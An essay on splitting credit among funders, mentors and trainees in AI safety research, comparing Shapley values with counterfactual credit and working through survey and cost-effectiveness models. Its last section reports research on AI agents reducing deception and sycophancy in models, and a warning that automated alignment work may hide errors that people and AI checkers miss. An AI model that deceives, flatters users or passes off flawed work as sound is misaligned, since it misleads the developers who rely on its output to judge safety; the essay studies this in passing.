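The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing credit in which the shares always add up to exactly the whole result. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a player's share as their "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". If the contributors join one at a time, each contributor's share is the amount by which the result grows when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining.

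The funder, the mentor and Ines can join in six orders. In every order, no research happens until the last of them joins, so the last one gets credit for all six years of it. Each comes last in two of the six orders, so on average each gets credit for two years, or a third of the total.

Sempere likes the Shapley value because it is the only rule that meets a few simple requirements. The credits must add up to the whole result. Contributors who play the same part must get the same credit, and someone who never adds anything must get none. The last requirement, which he calls order indifference, is that nobody can gain by joining earlier or later. Mathematicians usually state it differently, requiring that a contributor's credit for two separate projects together equals the sum of its credits for each.

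The rule is more interesting when one contributor could replace another. Suppose either a foundation or a university can train Ines, so the research needs her and at least one of the two.

| Order of joining | Who makes the research possible |
|---|---|
| Ines, foundation, university | foundation |
| Ines, university, foundation | university |
| foundation, Ines, university | Ines |
| university, Ines, foundation | Ines |
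| foundation, university, Ines | Ines |
| university, foundation, Ines | Ines |

Ines gets two thirds of the credit, or four years. The foundation and the university get one sixth each, or one year.

With *n* possible funders, Ines joins first in one order out of every *n* + 1. In all the other orders, her joining makes the research possible, so her share of the credit is *n* / (*n* + 1). The funders split the rest equally. A single possible funder gets half the credit, and three possible funders get a twelfth each.

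Sempere found the same pattern in hiring. In his example, several equally good applicants want one job, and none of them has anything else useful to do. The employer is in Ines's position, because the work can't happen without it. With three applicants, the employer gets 75% of the credit and each applicant about 8%. The general formula Sempere suspected but hadn't proved is off by one, so his figures for seven applicants are really those for six. With seven, the employer should get 87.5% and each applicant less than 2%. So by this rule too, a funder whose trainee beat six equally good people to a job can claim very little, and has to share it with the trainee.

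### Which number answers which question

The foundation's counterfactual credit is zero if the university would have trained Ines, and all six years if it wouldn't have. The foundation needs this number to decide whether to pay, because a sixth of the credit would be a poor reason to pay for training that the university is about to provide anyway.

The Shapley value is more useful for adding up several organisations' reports. If the foundation, the university and Ines report one, one and four years, a donor who adds these figures will get the correct total of six.

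The foundation still has to know whether the university was a real alternative. If the university would never have trained Ines, it doesn't belong in the calculation, and she and the foundation get three years each. Often the foundation can only guess. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that the university would have stepped in, it can average the two cases:

- expected Shapley value: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 years
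- expected counterfactual credit: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 years

These figures are close only because 70% is near 75%, where both measures give 1.5 years. Above 75%, the foundation can claim more by using the Shapley value, and below it, by using counterfactual credit. The Shapley value therefore gives more credit than the counterfactual measure to grants that probably weren't needed, and less to grants that were.

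### The case for using Shapley values to make decisions

Sempere wants people to use Shapley values to choose projects as well as to report on them. In his main example, two donors have $1,000 each. They could jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10. If they fund the large project, each gets counterfactual credit for all 15 units, because the project needed both donors. If they fund the small ones, each gets credit for only 10. Donors who want as much counterfactual credit as possible would therefore choose the large project, although the small ones do 20 units of good in total. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 units for the large project and 10 for a small one, so donors who want the highest Shapley value would choose the small projects.

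The example is less damaging to counterfactual credit than it looks. A donor who expects the other to fund a small project would achieve nothing by paying for half of the large one. The donors end up with the large project only if each expects the other to choose it, and then switching alone really would reduce the total from 15 to 10. Their problem is that they haven't talked to each other. If they discussed what their combined $2,000 could achieve, they would choose the small projects without calculating anyone's share.

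In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) discussed choices with this structure. He argued that someone who has done the best they can, given what others are doing, may still not have done what they ought. In his view, they should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better by acting together, and whether they could persuade its members to do so.

Sempere also worries about people who take one another's contributions for granted. Suppose a government builds vaccination clinics that hardly anyone uses until a charity sends parents reminders. Each one's Shapley value is the same whichever acts first, but people may be inclined to give whichever acts second all the credit for the extra vaccinations. Training funders and employers could easily make this mistake about each other, with the funder taking the jobs for granted and the employer taking the trainees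 for granted.

He also argues that contributors can understate the cost of a result by counting only their own spending. Suppose that saving a life takes a charity, an evaluator that recommends it, a philosopher who makes it popular and a donor, and that each spends $5,000. Each can truthfully claim to have saved a life for $5,000, but saving another life in the same way would cost $20,000. A training funder may be in a similar position. If it compares a $30,000 fellowship with six years of research, it leaves out six years of salary that somebody else paid.

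A funder can avoid claiming too much credit without Shapley values by subtracting the good that the employer's money and the mentor's time would otherwise have done. But funders don't always do this, and a funder that reports Shapley values will look less cost-effective than one that doesn't.

### Parfit's miners

Parfit thought it was a mistake to divide a result into shares, at least when deciding what to do. In one of his examples, floodwater is rising around a hundred trapped miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save them. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people elsewhere without help. That person should go, because the other four would save the miners anyway. But if all five stood on the platform, each one's share would be 20 lives, so comparing shares would seem to favour staying and letting the ten die.

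The foundation is in the same position if the university would have trained Ines anyway. A foundation that chose grants by its share of the credit would prefer this grant, for which it is credited with one year of research, to a project that added ten months of research and had no other funder.

We could try to correct the share by subtracting what the fifth rescuer takes away from the others. By joining, they reduce each of the other four shares from 25 lives to 20, a total loss of 20, which cancels their own share of 20. The corrected share is zero, so the rescuer should save the ten instead.

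Parfit then changed the example so that only four people are available, the platform needs all four, and one of them could instead save fifty others alone. That rescuer's share of the hundred miners is 25 lives, so going by shares, they should leave to save the fifty, and the hundred miners will die. To get the right answer, we also have to count the 75 lives the rescuer adds to the other three shares, for a total of 100. The same is true of the other three, so every rescuer gets credit for all hundred miners.

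Parfit accepted that each of the four saves a hundred lives, with the help of the others. In his view, an act benefits people if they would have been worse off without it, however many other acts were also necessary. So the funder, the mentor and Ines can each claim six years, and the only error would be to add their claims together.

A defender of Shapley values can answer that these simple shares leave out what contributors could achieve without one another, which Sempere's calculations include. In the four-person rescue, the rescuer with another option could save fifty people alone. They therefore add 50 lives if they join first, second or third, and 100 if they join last, so their Shapley value is the average, 62.5. If they leave to save the fifty, it is only 50. In the five-person rescue, the values are 26 for joining the others and 28 for leaving, so both comparisons now favour the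 right choice.

If the number of lives that smaller groups could save stays the same, each additional life that a group of *n* people saves raises every member's Shapley value by 1/*n* of a life. The choice that gives a rescuer the highest Shapley value is therefore always the one that saves the most lives. But the rescuer could find this choice more easily by comparing the total lives saved, which are 100 and 50 in one case and 100 and 110 in the other.

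### Credit for a grant that changed nothing

The Shapley value can seem too generous even as a way of reporting results. The foundation gets a year of credit for training Ines although the university would have trained her. More strangely, the university also gets a year, although it did nothing. Sempere gives a similar case in which one donor spends $1 million on malaria nets, and another would have spent $500,000 on them if the first had not. The second donor gets $250,000 of the credit even if it then has no other use for its money.

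He answers that the alternative is worse, because if everyone who could be replaced got nothing, nobody would get credit for inventing calculus. That is a good reply if the credit is a reward, since a field that never rewarded replaceable funders might end up with too few of them, but it doesn't help a foundation choose between two grants.

The objection is stronger when one party has already committed. Suppose the university has enrolled Ines and paid for her course, and the foundation then offers her a second training place that teaches the same things. A careless Shapley calculation still credits the foundation with a year. A supporter of Shapley values can reply that the university's decision has already been made, so the calculation should treat it as fixed and give the foundation no credit.

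That seems right for a single grant, but large funders deal with one another every year. If the foundation always waits to see what the university will pay for, the university may start waiting too. A large funder that treats everyone else's plans as fixed could be ignoring its own influence on them.

Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made any difference, given what the other did. In 1984 Parfit argued that each still acted wrongly, because the two acts together harmed the victim. Parfit (1988) changed his mind in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft which concludes that we never need to appeal to what people do together. On this view, an act counts as a harm or a benefit only if it was necessary for the outcome, and the two gunmen deserve blame because of what they intended and had reason to believe.

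Philosophers still disagree about this. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* defends something close to the earlier view, that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of harmful acts. However, it gives no moral weight to merely taking part.

Parfit's later view fits with judging a funder's staff by what they could have known and separately reporting what a grant achieved. The staff may deserve praise for a grant that turns out to have been unnecessary, but the foundation shouldn't add six years to its results.

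Parfit also considered gunmen who agree beforehand that both will shoot. Neither would have acted without the other's promise, so each makes a difference by agreeing, though not by firing. The same could be true of two foundations that each promise to support a new fellowship only if the other does. Once the fellowship is running, either might be willing to cover the whole cost. A foundation that considered only whether the fellowship would continue without its money would overlook its role in getting the fellowship started.

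### Who counts as a contributor

The Shapley value depends heavily on how we list the contributors. Sempere imagines an Indian state of 10 million people that vaccinates 30% of them. A charity's reminders raise this to 35%, or another 500,000 people. The government and the charity were both necessary for these extra vaccinations, so the charity gets credit for half of them, or 250,000. If we instead count the government as ten agencies, each of them necessary, the charity gets one eleventh of the credit, or about 45,000 vaccinations. Its cost per vaccination then rises from $0.40 to $2.20, even though nobody has done anything differently.

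Funders can be hard to count too. The *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* looks at spending on projects that support the effective altruism movement. It found that Open Philanthropy gave $299 million between 2021 and 2023, and that the next two largest funders, GiveWell and EA Funds, received money from Open Philanthropy. Suppose that either Open Philanthropy or EA Funds could have paid to train Ines. Each gets one year if we treat them as separate, but if we treat them as a single funder because Open Philanthropy largely pays for EA Funds, that funder gets three.

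A contributor can even enlarge its share on purpose. Suppose the funder, the mentor, the programme and Ines are all necessary, so each gets a quarter of the credit. The programme then announces that a sister charity must approve every fellow. The sister charity might now be necessary too, in which case each of the five would get a fifth. The programme and its sister charity would together have 40% of the credit, up from the programme's 25%, though they had added only an approval step.

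The list also has no natural end. Ines's research depended on her parents, her mathematics teachers and the inventors of neural networks. If a hundred people were all necessary, an equal split gives the funder 1%. Parfit proposed that the group that benefits others is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the benefit by all acting differently. He used this rule to exclude people who plainly had nothing to do with the benefit, not to divide credit. When either a foundation or a university could have trained Ines, the smallest such group is Ines alone, so the rule would leave out both funders.

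The list should probably depend on its purpose. A funder and its grantees might agree to include only organisations whose future decisions the report could influence. That would leave out Ines's parents but keep the employer. Such a list would be a convention, but if everyone published the same one, donors could at least add up the results.

Even then, the calculation would be demanding. To estimate counterfactual credit, a funder has to imagine only one world in which it didn't pay, but the Shapley value requires an estimate for every combination of contributors. Five contributors can form 32 combinations, including the empty one, and twenty can form more than a million. Funders already struggle to estimate what would have happened without one grant. Sempere wondered at the end of his post whether he was just counting beans, and admitted he didn't have a good answer.

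### How Open Philanthropy divided credit

In practice, large funders have used much simpler rules. In autumn 2020, Eli Rose and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy surveyed people who worked on, or were interested in, problems that could affect the long-term future, including AI safety. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the aim was to learn which projects had helped these people, so that Open Philanthropy could make better grants.

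Advisers suggested inviting people whose work they valued enough that they would give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep any one of them from being magically barred from the field. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied (just under 90%). Open Philanthropy paid them $200 each for probably about three hours' work.

Some of these careers seemed far more valuable than others, so Open Philanthropy gave each respondent a weight. Someone with a weight of 80 counted as much as two people with weights of 40. One adviser proposed a weight for each of the 217 respondents, others changed the ones they disagreed with, and Open Philanthropy adjusted and averaged the results. Most weights were below 100, but a few were much higher.

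Rose admitted that the weights were guesses. People who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights, because they had had more time to do something impressive. Six respondents who worked at or were close to Open Philanthropy all got the same weight, to avoid the awkwardness of ranking them. Leaving out everyone with a weight of 25 or less, about 30% of the sample, made little difference to the main results.

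Respondents then rated 34 organisations, books, websites and other influences. Open Philanthropy turned each rating into impact points:

| Effect on the respondent's positive impact | Helped | Hindered |
|---|---|---|
| slight | +1 | −1 |
| ordinary | +3 | −3 |
| large | +10 | −10 |

Respondents could choose more than one rating for the same influence. If someone answered that an organisation had slightly hindered them and also helped them, the organisation received the average, (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 point. In the weighted results, points were multiplied by the respondent's weight, so that 1 point would become 80 for a respondent with a weight of 80. Open Philanthropy then worked out each influence's share of all the points.

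The weights could make a large difference for a single organisation. OpenAI did much better with them than without, because its employees tended to have high weights and to think that working there had increased their impact.

Respondents also named their most important influences in their own words, and some answers covered two contributors. When someone named one of the programmes run jointly by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that taught reasoning skills, each organisation got half the credit. When someone named careers coaching from 80,000 Hours, 80,000 Hours and the coach each got half.

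The Shapley value would also give these halves if both contributors were necessary, but Open Philanthropy didn't calculate them that way. It called the splits a subjective judgement, and the equal division between the two organisations followed a recommendation from Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality.

Organisations received 60–70% of the impact that respondents reported for the 34 influences. Books, articles and other writing received 20–30%, and local groups and discussion forums 10–20%. The organisations' figure depends on what was on the list, so it can't be read as the share of these people's careers that organisations could claim. When respondents could name anything, about 62% of their answers were things that Open Philanthropy didn't assign to a particular organisation, piece of writing, forum or person, such as a supportive family or an altruistic character.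 Organisations received about 40% of the remaining 38%, or roughly 15% of all answers.

The points also have no fixed connection with what would have happened otherwise. Someone who would have entered the field anyway could still give ten organisations 30 points between them for their help, while someone whose whole career depended on one workshop could give it only 10.

Open Philanthropy was on the list, and it recommended mostly ignoring its own position. It came first or second when respondents chose from the list, but 13th or 15th when they answered from memory. It had run the survey and could see who wrote each answer, so some respondents may have credited it out of politeness. A more important problem for a training funder is that nobody knew whether respondents were also giving Open Philanthropy credit for the other organisations it had funded. If they were, the same help could be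 counted under both the programme and its funder; otherwise, Open Philanthropy's score left out most of what its money had done.

As Rose points out, the survey mostly covered success stories. Advisers had chosen people with promising careers, so it included very little about people who started on the same path and left. It can suggest how to divide credit for those who succeeded, but not how many others had the same training and went back to ordinary jobs.

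According to Bergal, about 60% of respondents to the same funder's 2023 survey named something her team was funding. This figure avoids part of the double counting, because each person counts once even if they named several programmes. But it gives the funder as much credit for someone who named one of its programmes alongside a parent, a book and a university lecturer as for someone who named four programmes it paid for.

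## A worked estimate from grant to credited research

To put a number on its claim, a funder needs a value for every part of the formula. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, commissioned the fullest published attempt in 2023, a set of models for comparing ways to bring people into the field. The modellers admitted that most of the inputs were guesses, but the models show how the steps of an estimate fit together.

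### The Center for AI Safety's model

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time research by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning, working at peak productivity. The research is done now, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them). Other work is weighted relative to this, so a professor counts as ten research scientists and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one.

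For each participant, the model adds up a career over 60 years:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) d*t*

The modellers calculate this once with the programme and once without it, and the difference is the programme's benefit. In their simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a scientist. They graduate in year 2 and work until year 60. With the programme, each produces an average of 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Without it, they would have worked on something irrelevant to safety and produced none. The programme therefore adds 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

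The full model gave these results for four student programmes and for two ways of paying researchers directly:

| What the money pays for | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| a student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
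| research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| one doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

In the model, research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed, on the grounds that early work can shape a fast-growing subject. At that rate, a year of research eight years from now counts for about a sixth of a year today. This matters a lot for students, who do most of their research much later. In the model, $1 million of undergraduate stipends buys 340 QARYs, down from 18,000 before the modellers allowed for discounting, changes in productivity and people leaving AI.

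Relevance matters even more. The modellers thought that two plausible views about which research is useful could change a result a thousandfold.

The modellers estimated that paying a single scientist for a year could produce 84 years of research. They assumed that this scientist was ten times as able as average and worked on a subject ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these factors gives 100, which discounting and slightly lower productivity reduce to 84. For the doctoral student, one of the modellers roughly calculated 100 × 0.5 for productivity × 0.1 for being a student × 5 years × 0.5 for discounting, or 12.5. More exact inputs reduce this to between 8 and 9.

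Another reader found every ability setting in the code equal to 1 and asked where the factor of ten came from. The published figure of 84 QARYs does depend on that factor. Without it, $1 million spent on scientists would buy about 17 QARYs, slightly fewer than the summer course. Most students in the model have an ability close to 1, so direct funding looks competitive largely because the modellers assumed it would go to much better people.

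The equation covers what participants would have done without the programme, which is the part in brackets in the funder's formula. It has no term for a candidate who loses a job to a participant, or for another funder who would have paid, so a funder would have to multiply the 340 for stipends by both *K* and *P* before claiming it.

### Two simpler conversions

Sam Holton applied the same unit to AI Safety Camp. The assessment for Arb had estimated that a new researcher cost up to $30,000. If each one costs $30,000 and does ten adjusted years of research, $1 million would buy about 333 adjusted years, close to the figure for the undergraduate stipends.

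A commenter replied that this was much too optimistic by CAIS's standards. CAIS gives engineers little weight, and at a discount of 20% a year, even an endless career is worth only five years of work done today. Holton then reduced the ten years to 4.5, assumed that half of the new researchers would become scientists, and didn't count the rest. This lowered the result to about 75 years per $1 million, and a three-year delay before the researchers started work would halve it. The estimate still counts people who would have found another way into the field.

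In 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania built a calculator for individual careers. It assumes by default that a career lasts 3.6 years, from graduation in 2029 until artificial general intelligence makes further human research pointless. The first two years each count as 0.3 of an average researcher's year and later years as 0.7, for a total of about 1.7 adjusted years. The student assumed that 30% of this work would not have happened otherwise, but doubted that anyone could measure the true share. The calculator therefore credits a new researcher with about half a year, whereas Holton had started with ten years.

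In the calculator, such a career is worth about $5 million a year in donations to the charities GiveWell recommends. That figure rests on the assumption that doubling the total research effort cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5%, which nobody has measured. It also leaves out the possibility that some safety research does harm, as one commenter pointed out. The half-year is more useful to a training funder because it shows how far a claim can fall when careers are short and researchers are replaceable.

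### One invented cohort

The numbers in this example are invented. A funder pays $50,000 each to train 100 people, for a total of $5 million. Sixty of them go on to work in the field for eight years each.

Without the training, 15 of those 60 would never have entered the field, 30 would have entered six months later, and 15 would have entered at the same time. The training therefore added 15 careers of eight years each and started 30 others six months earlier.

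Suppose the share left after displacement is one third, as leaders' average valuations of their first and second choices implied when the number of posts is fixed. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance another funder would have paid for the training.

| Step | Years of research | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| count everyone in the field: 60 × 8 | 480 | $10,400 |
| subtract what they would have done anyway: 15 × 8 + 30 × 0.5 | 135 | $37,000 |
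| keep the third that survives displacement | 45 | $111,000 |
| allow for an even chance of another funder | 22.5 | $222,000 |

The funder can claim 22.5 of the 480 years of research it might have put in an annual report. No single assumption is extreme, but the funder keeps 28% of the total at one step, a third of that at the next and half of that at the last, which leaves less than 5%.

The estimate also has to include the value of the freed money. If the other funder's next-best project would add 15 years of research, a 50% chance of making it possible is worth 7.5 years, which raises the total credit to 30 years.

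The $222,000 doesn't include salaries. When a trainee takes a post that the runner-up would otherwise have filled, the employer would have paid the salary anyway. But if the post would have stayed empty, each extra year of research also costs a year's salary, money that might have done some good elsewhere. A funder comparing training with hiring an experienced researcher needs to include that cost.

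### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes one input, holds the others fixed, and excludes freed money. When the number of people who would never have entered changes, the number who would have entered at the same time changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Input | Low value | Credit in years | High value | Credit in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trainees who would never have entered (15) | 5 | 9.2 | 30 | 42.5 |
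| chance that nobody else would have paid (0.5) | 0.2 | 9 | 0.9 | 40.5 |
| share left after displacement (one third) | 0.2 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 47.3 |
| years that each new entrant stays (8) | 3 | 10 | 12 | 32.5 |
| speed-up for each of the 30 (6 months) | none | 20 | 2 years | 30 |

The number of trainees who would never have entered changes the answer most, by a factor of 4.6. The chance that nobody else would have paid, *P*, changes it by a factor of 4.5, and displacement by a factor of 3.5. These factors depend on ranges set by judgement, so the order isn't firm. A small funder backing a popular programme might need a *P* well below 0.2, and then *P* would matter most.

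Speed-ups add little to the total, considering how many trainees have one. The 30 people who gain six months each contribute 15 years, compared with 120 years from the 15 people who gain eight years each. A funder who moved two people from "six months later" to "never" would add another 15 years to the bracket, as much as all 30 speed-ups.

The number of trainees who enter the field may not affect the funder's credit at all. If 80 of the 100 enter instead of 60, but the additional 20 would have entered at the same time anyway, the credit is still 22.5 years. The programme could nevertheless truthfully report a placement rate of 80% instead of 60% in its next appeal.

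If the first three inputs all take their low values, the credit falls to 2.2 years, at about $2.3 million per credited year. If they all take their high values, it rises to about 161 years, at $31,000 per credited year. Either combination is unlikely, but a funder who hasn't measured any of the three inputs can't rule out much of the range between them.

### One exceptional researcher

Suppose instead that one of the 60 researchers achieves as much each year as twenty of the others, which raises the total before any deductions from 480 years to 632. The funder's credit depends on what this person would have done without the training, and on whether anyone else could have done the work.

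| Without the training, the exceptional researcher would have | Credit if a third of their work survives displacement | Credit if all of it does |
|---|---|---|
| never entered the field | 47.8 years | 101.2 years |
| entered six months later | 24.1 years | 27.4 years |
| entered at the same time | 22.5 years | 22.5 years |

The last column is more realistic for someone who starts an organisation or who is so far ahead of the runner-up that a replacement would have achieved very little. In that column, the funder's claim for the whole cohort could be either 22.5 or 101 years, depending on one person.

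As Thomas-Walters pointed out, the best trainees are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. Other fellowships would have accepted them, and a university would have paid for a doctorate. But if there is a 1 in 20 chance that this researcher would never have entered, and nobody else could have done the work, the funder earns 4 years of credit, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary trainee who would certainly never have entered. A programme that turned away its strongest applicants because they would probably succeed without it could therefore be making a serious mistake.

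A funder planning its next grant can't count on finding such a person. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* accepts that researchers' ability may turn out to vary by several orders of magnitude once their publications are known, but doubts that anyone could confidently predict such large differences beforehand. It gives the undergraduates and high school students in the programmes it models an average ability between 0.9 and 1.1.

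A funder looking back at an old grant would do better to investigate the exceptional researcher's career in detail, including the other offers that person had at the time, than to survey the other 59 again. The funder already knows who the exceptional researcher was, and may be tempted to put that person in the top row of the table for that reason.

### How long the research will stay valuable

The cohort's eight years extend into the 2030s, and by then AI may do most alignment research. AI companies already expect to hand their safety research over to AI, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* In the 80,000 Hours appeal *It's still up to us in 2027* (November 2026), Rodriguez urged people to move into AI safety at once because 2027 could be the last year most of them can make a difference, but allowed that there may be more time.

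Suppose the trainees' work stops being useful on a certain date because AI can do all of it.

| Years of useful work before that date | Credit | Cost per credited year | Share of credit from speed-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | $1,000,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 10 years | $500,000 | 25% |
| 8 | 22.5 years | $222,000 | 11% |

Speed-ups matter much more as the time left gets shorter. With a fixed end date, each one adds research instead of only moving it earlier.

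CAIS's discount of 20% a year has an effect similar to a deadline's, but milder. It roughly halves the original cohort's credit, from 22.5 years to 11.7, about a fifth of which comes from speed-ups.

The date will probably differ between kinds of research. AI is already good at finding ways to correct faults that people can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten such faults to reduce in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score, repeating this cycle for up to two days. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents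 had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods, and gave them up to eight hours each. The people covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents found a method better than the best human proposal. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing for training, while the people were paid $150 an hour.

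The contest was somewhat unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. But Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the human ideas didn't help. For problems like these, a new researcher's suggestions may already add little.

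In an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found much the same on a different problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They report that their agents outperformed human researchers. In one test, the agents closed almost the whole gap between the weakly supervised model and one trained on correct answers. This took 800 hours of research and cost about $18,000 ($22 an hour, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*).

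These results reduce the credit a funder can claim for trainees who mostly run experiments. AI agents can now work through much of the backlog that made such people hard to replace in 2024, so a funder who trained someone for this work that year may have to count only two or three years of their later research instead of eight.

People still had to decide which faults mattered and how to measure them. When the agents in Chen and colleagues' study worked towards a single benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to others, so a poor choice of measures could have made the whole effort useless. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects AI to automate experiments before it automates the design of good measures, because progress in designing measures is hard to verify. If so, automating experiments will make people who can design those measures more valuable,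 at least for a while.

Judging which projects are worth doing also seems harder to automate. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten safety researchers score research proposals written by an AI model, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They then made a test from 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher had confidently scored one well above the other. The best AI model chose the higher-scored proposal 60% of the time, and most of the other models did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose it 77% of the time.

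This is a fairly small advantage to base a whole career on. The 77% applies only to pairs with a clear favourite. Baig and colleagues report that, across all pairs of proposals for the same question, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time before any discussion, barely better than chance. Some of these researchers came from MATS, and all had between six months and four years of experience, so they were similar to the people a training funder pays for. The best model also reached 69% on pairs that answered different questions. Future models could catch up quite quickly.

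Whole research projects require this kind of judgement repeatedly. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after testing them on poor data. The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work.

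AI could also take over this work before it can do it reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research may look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had made the next system safe. A trainee who can find such errors may be worth more in 2029 than in 2026, but only an unusually good trainee could do so, and few programmes have tested their fellows for this skill.

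Researchers who remain useful may also get much more done. Suppose the cohort has only three years, but each person achieves three times as much by directing AI agents. The funder's credit would then equal 30 years of today's work, more than the initial 22.5. The runners-up could direct the same agents, so the share left after displacement wouldn't necessarily rise.
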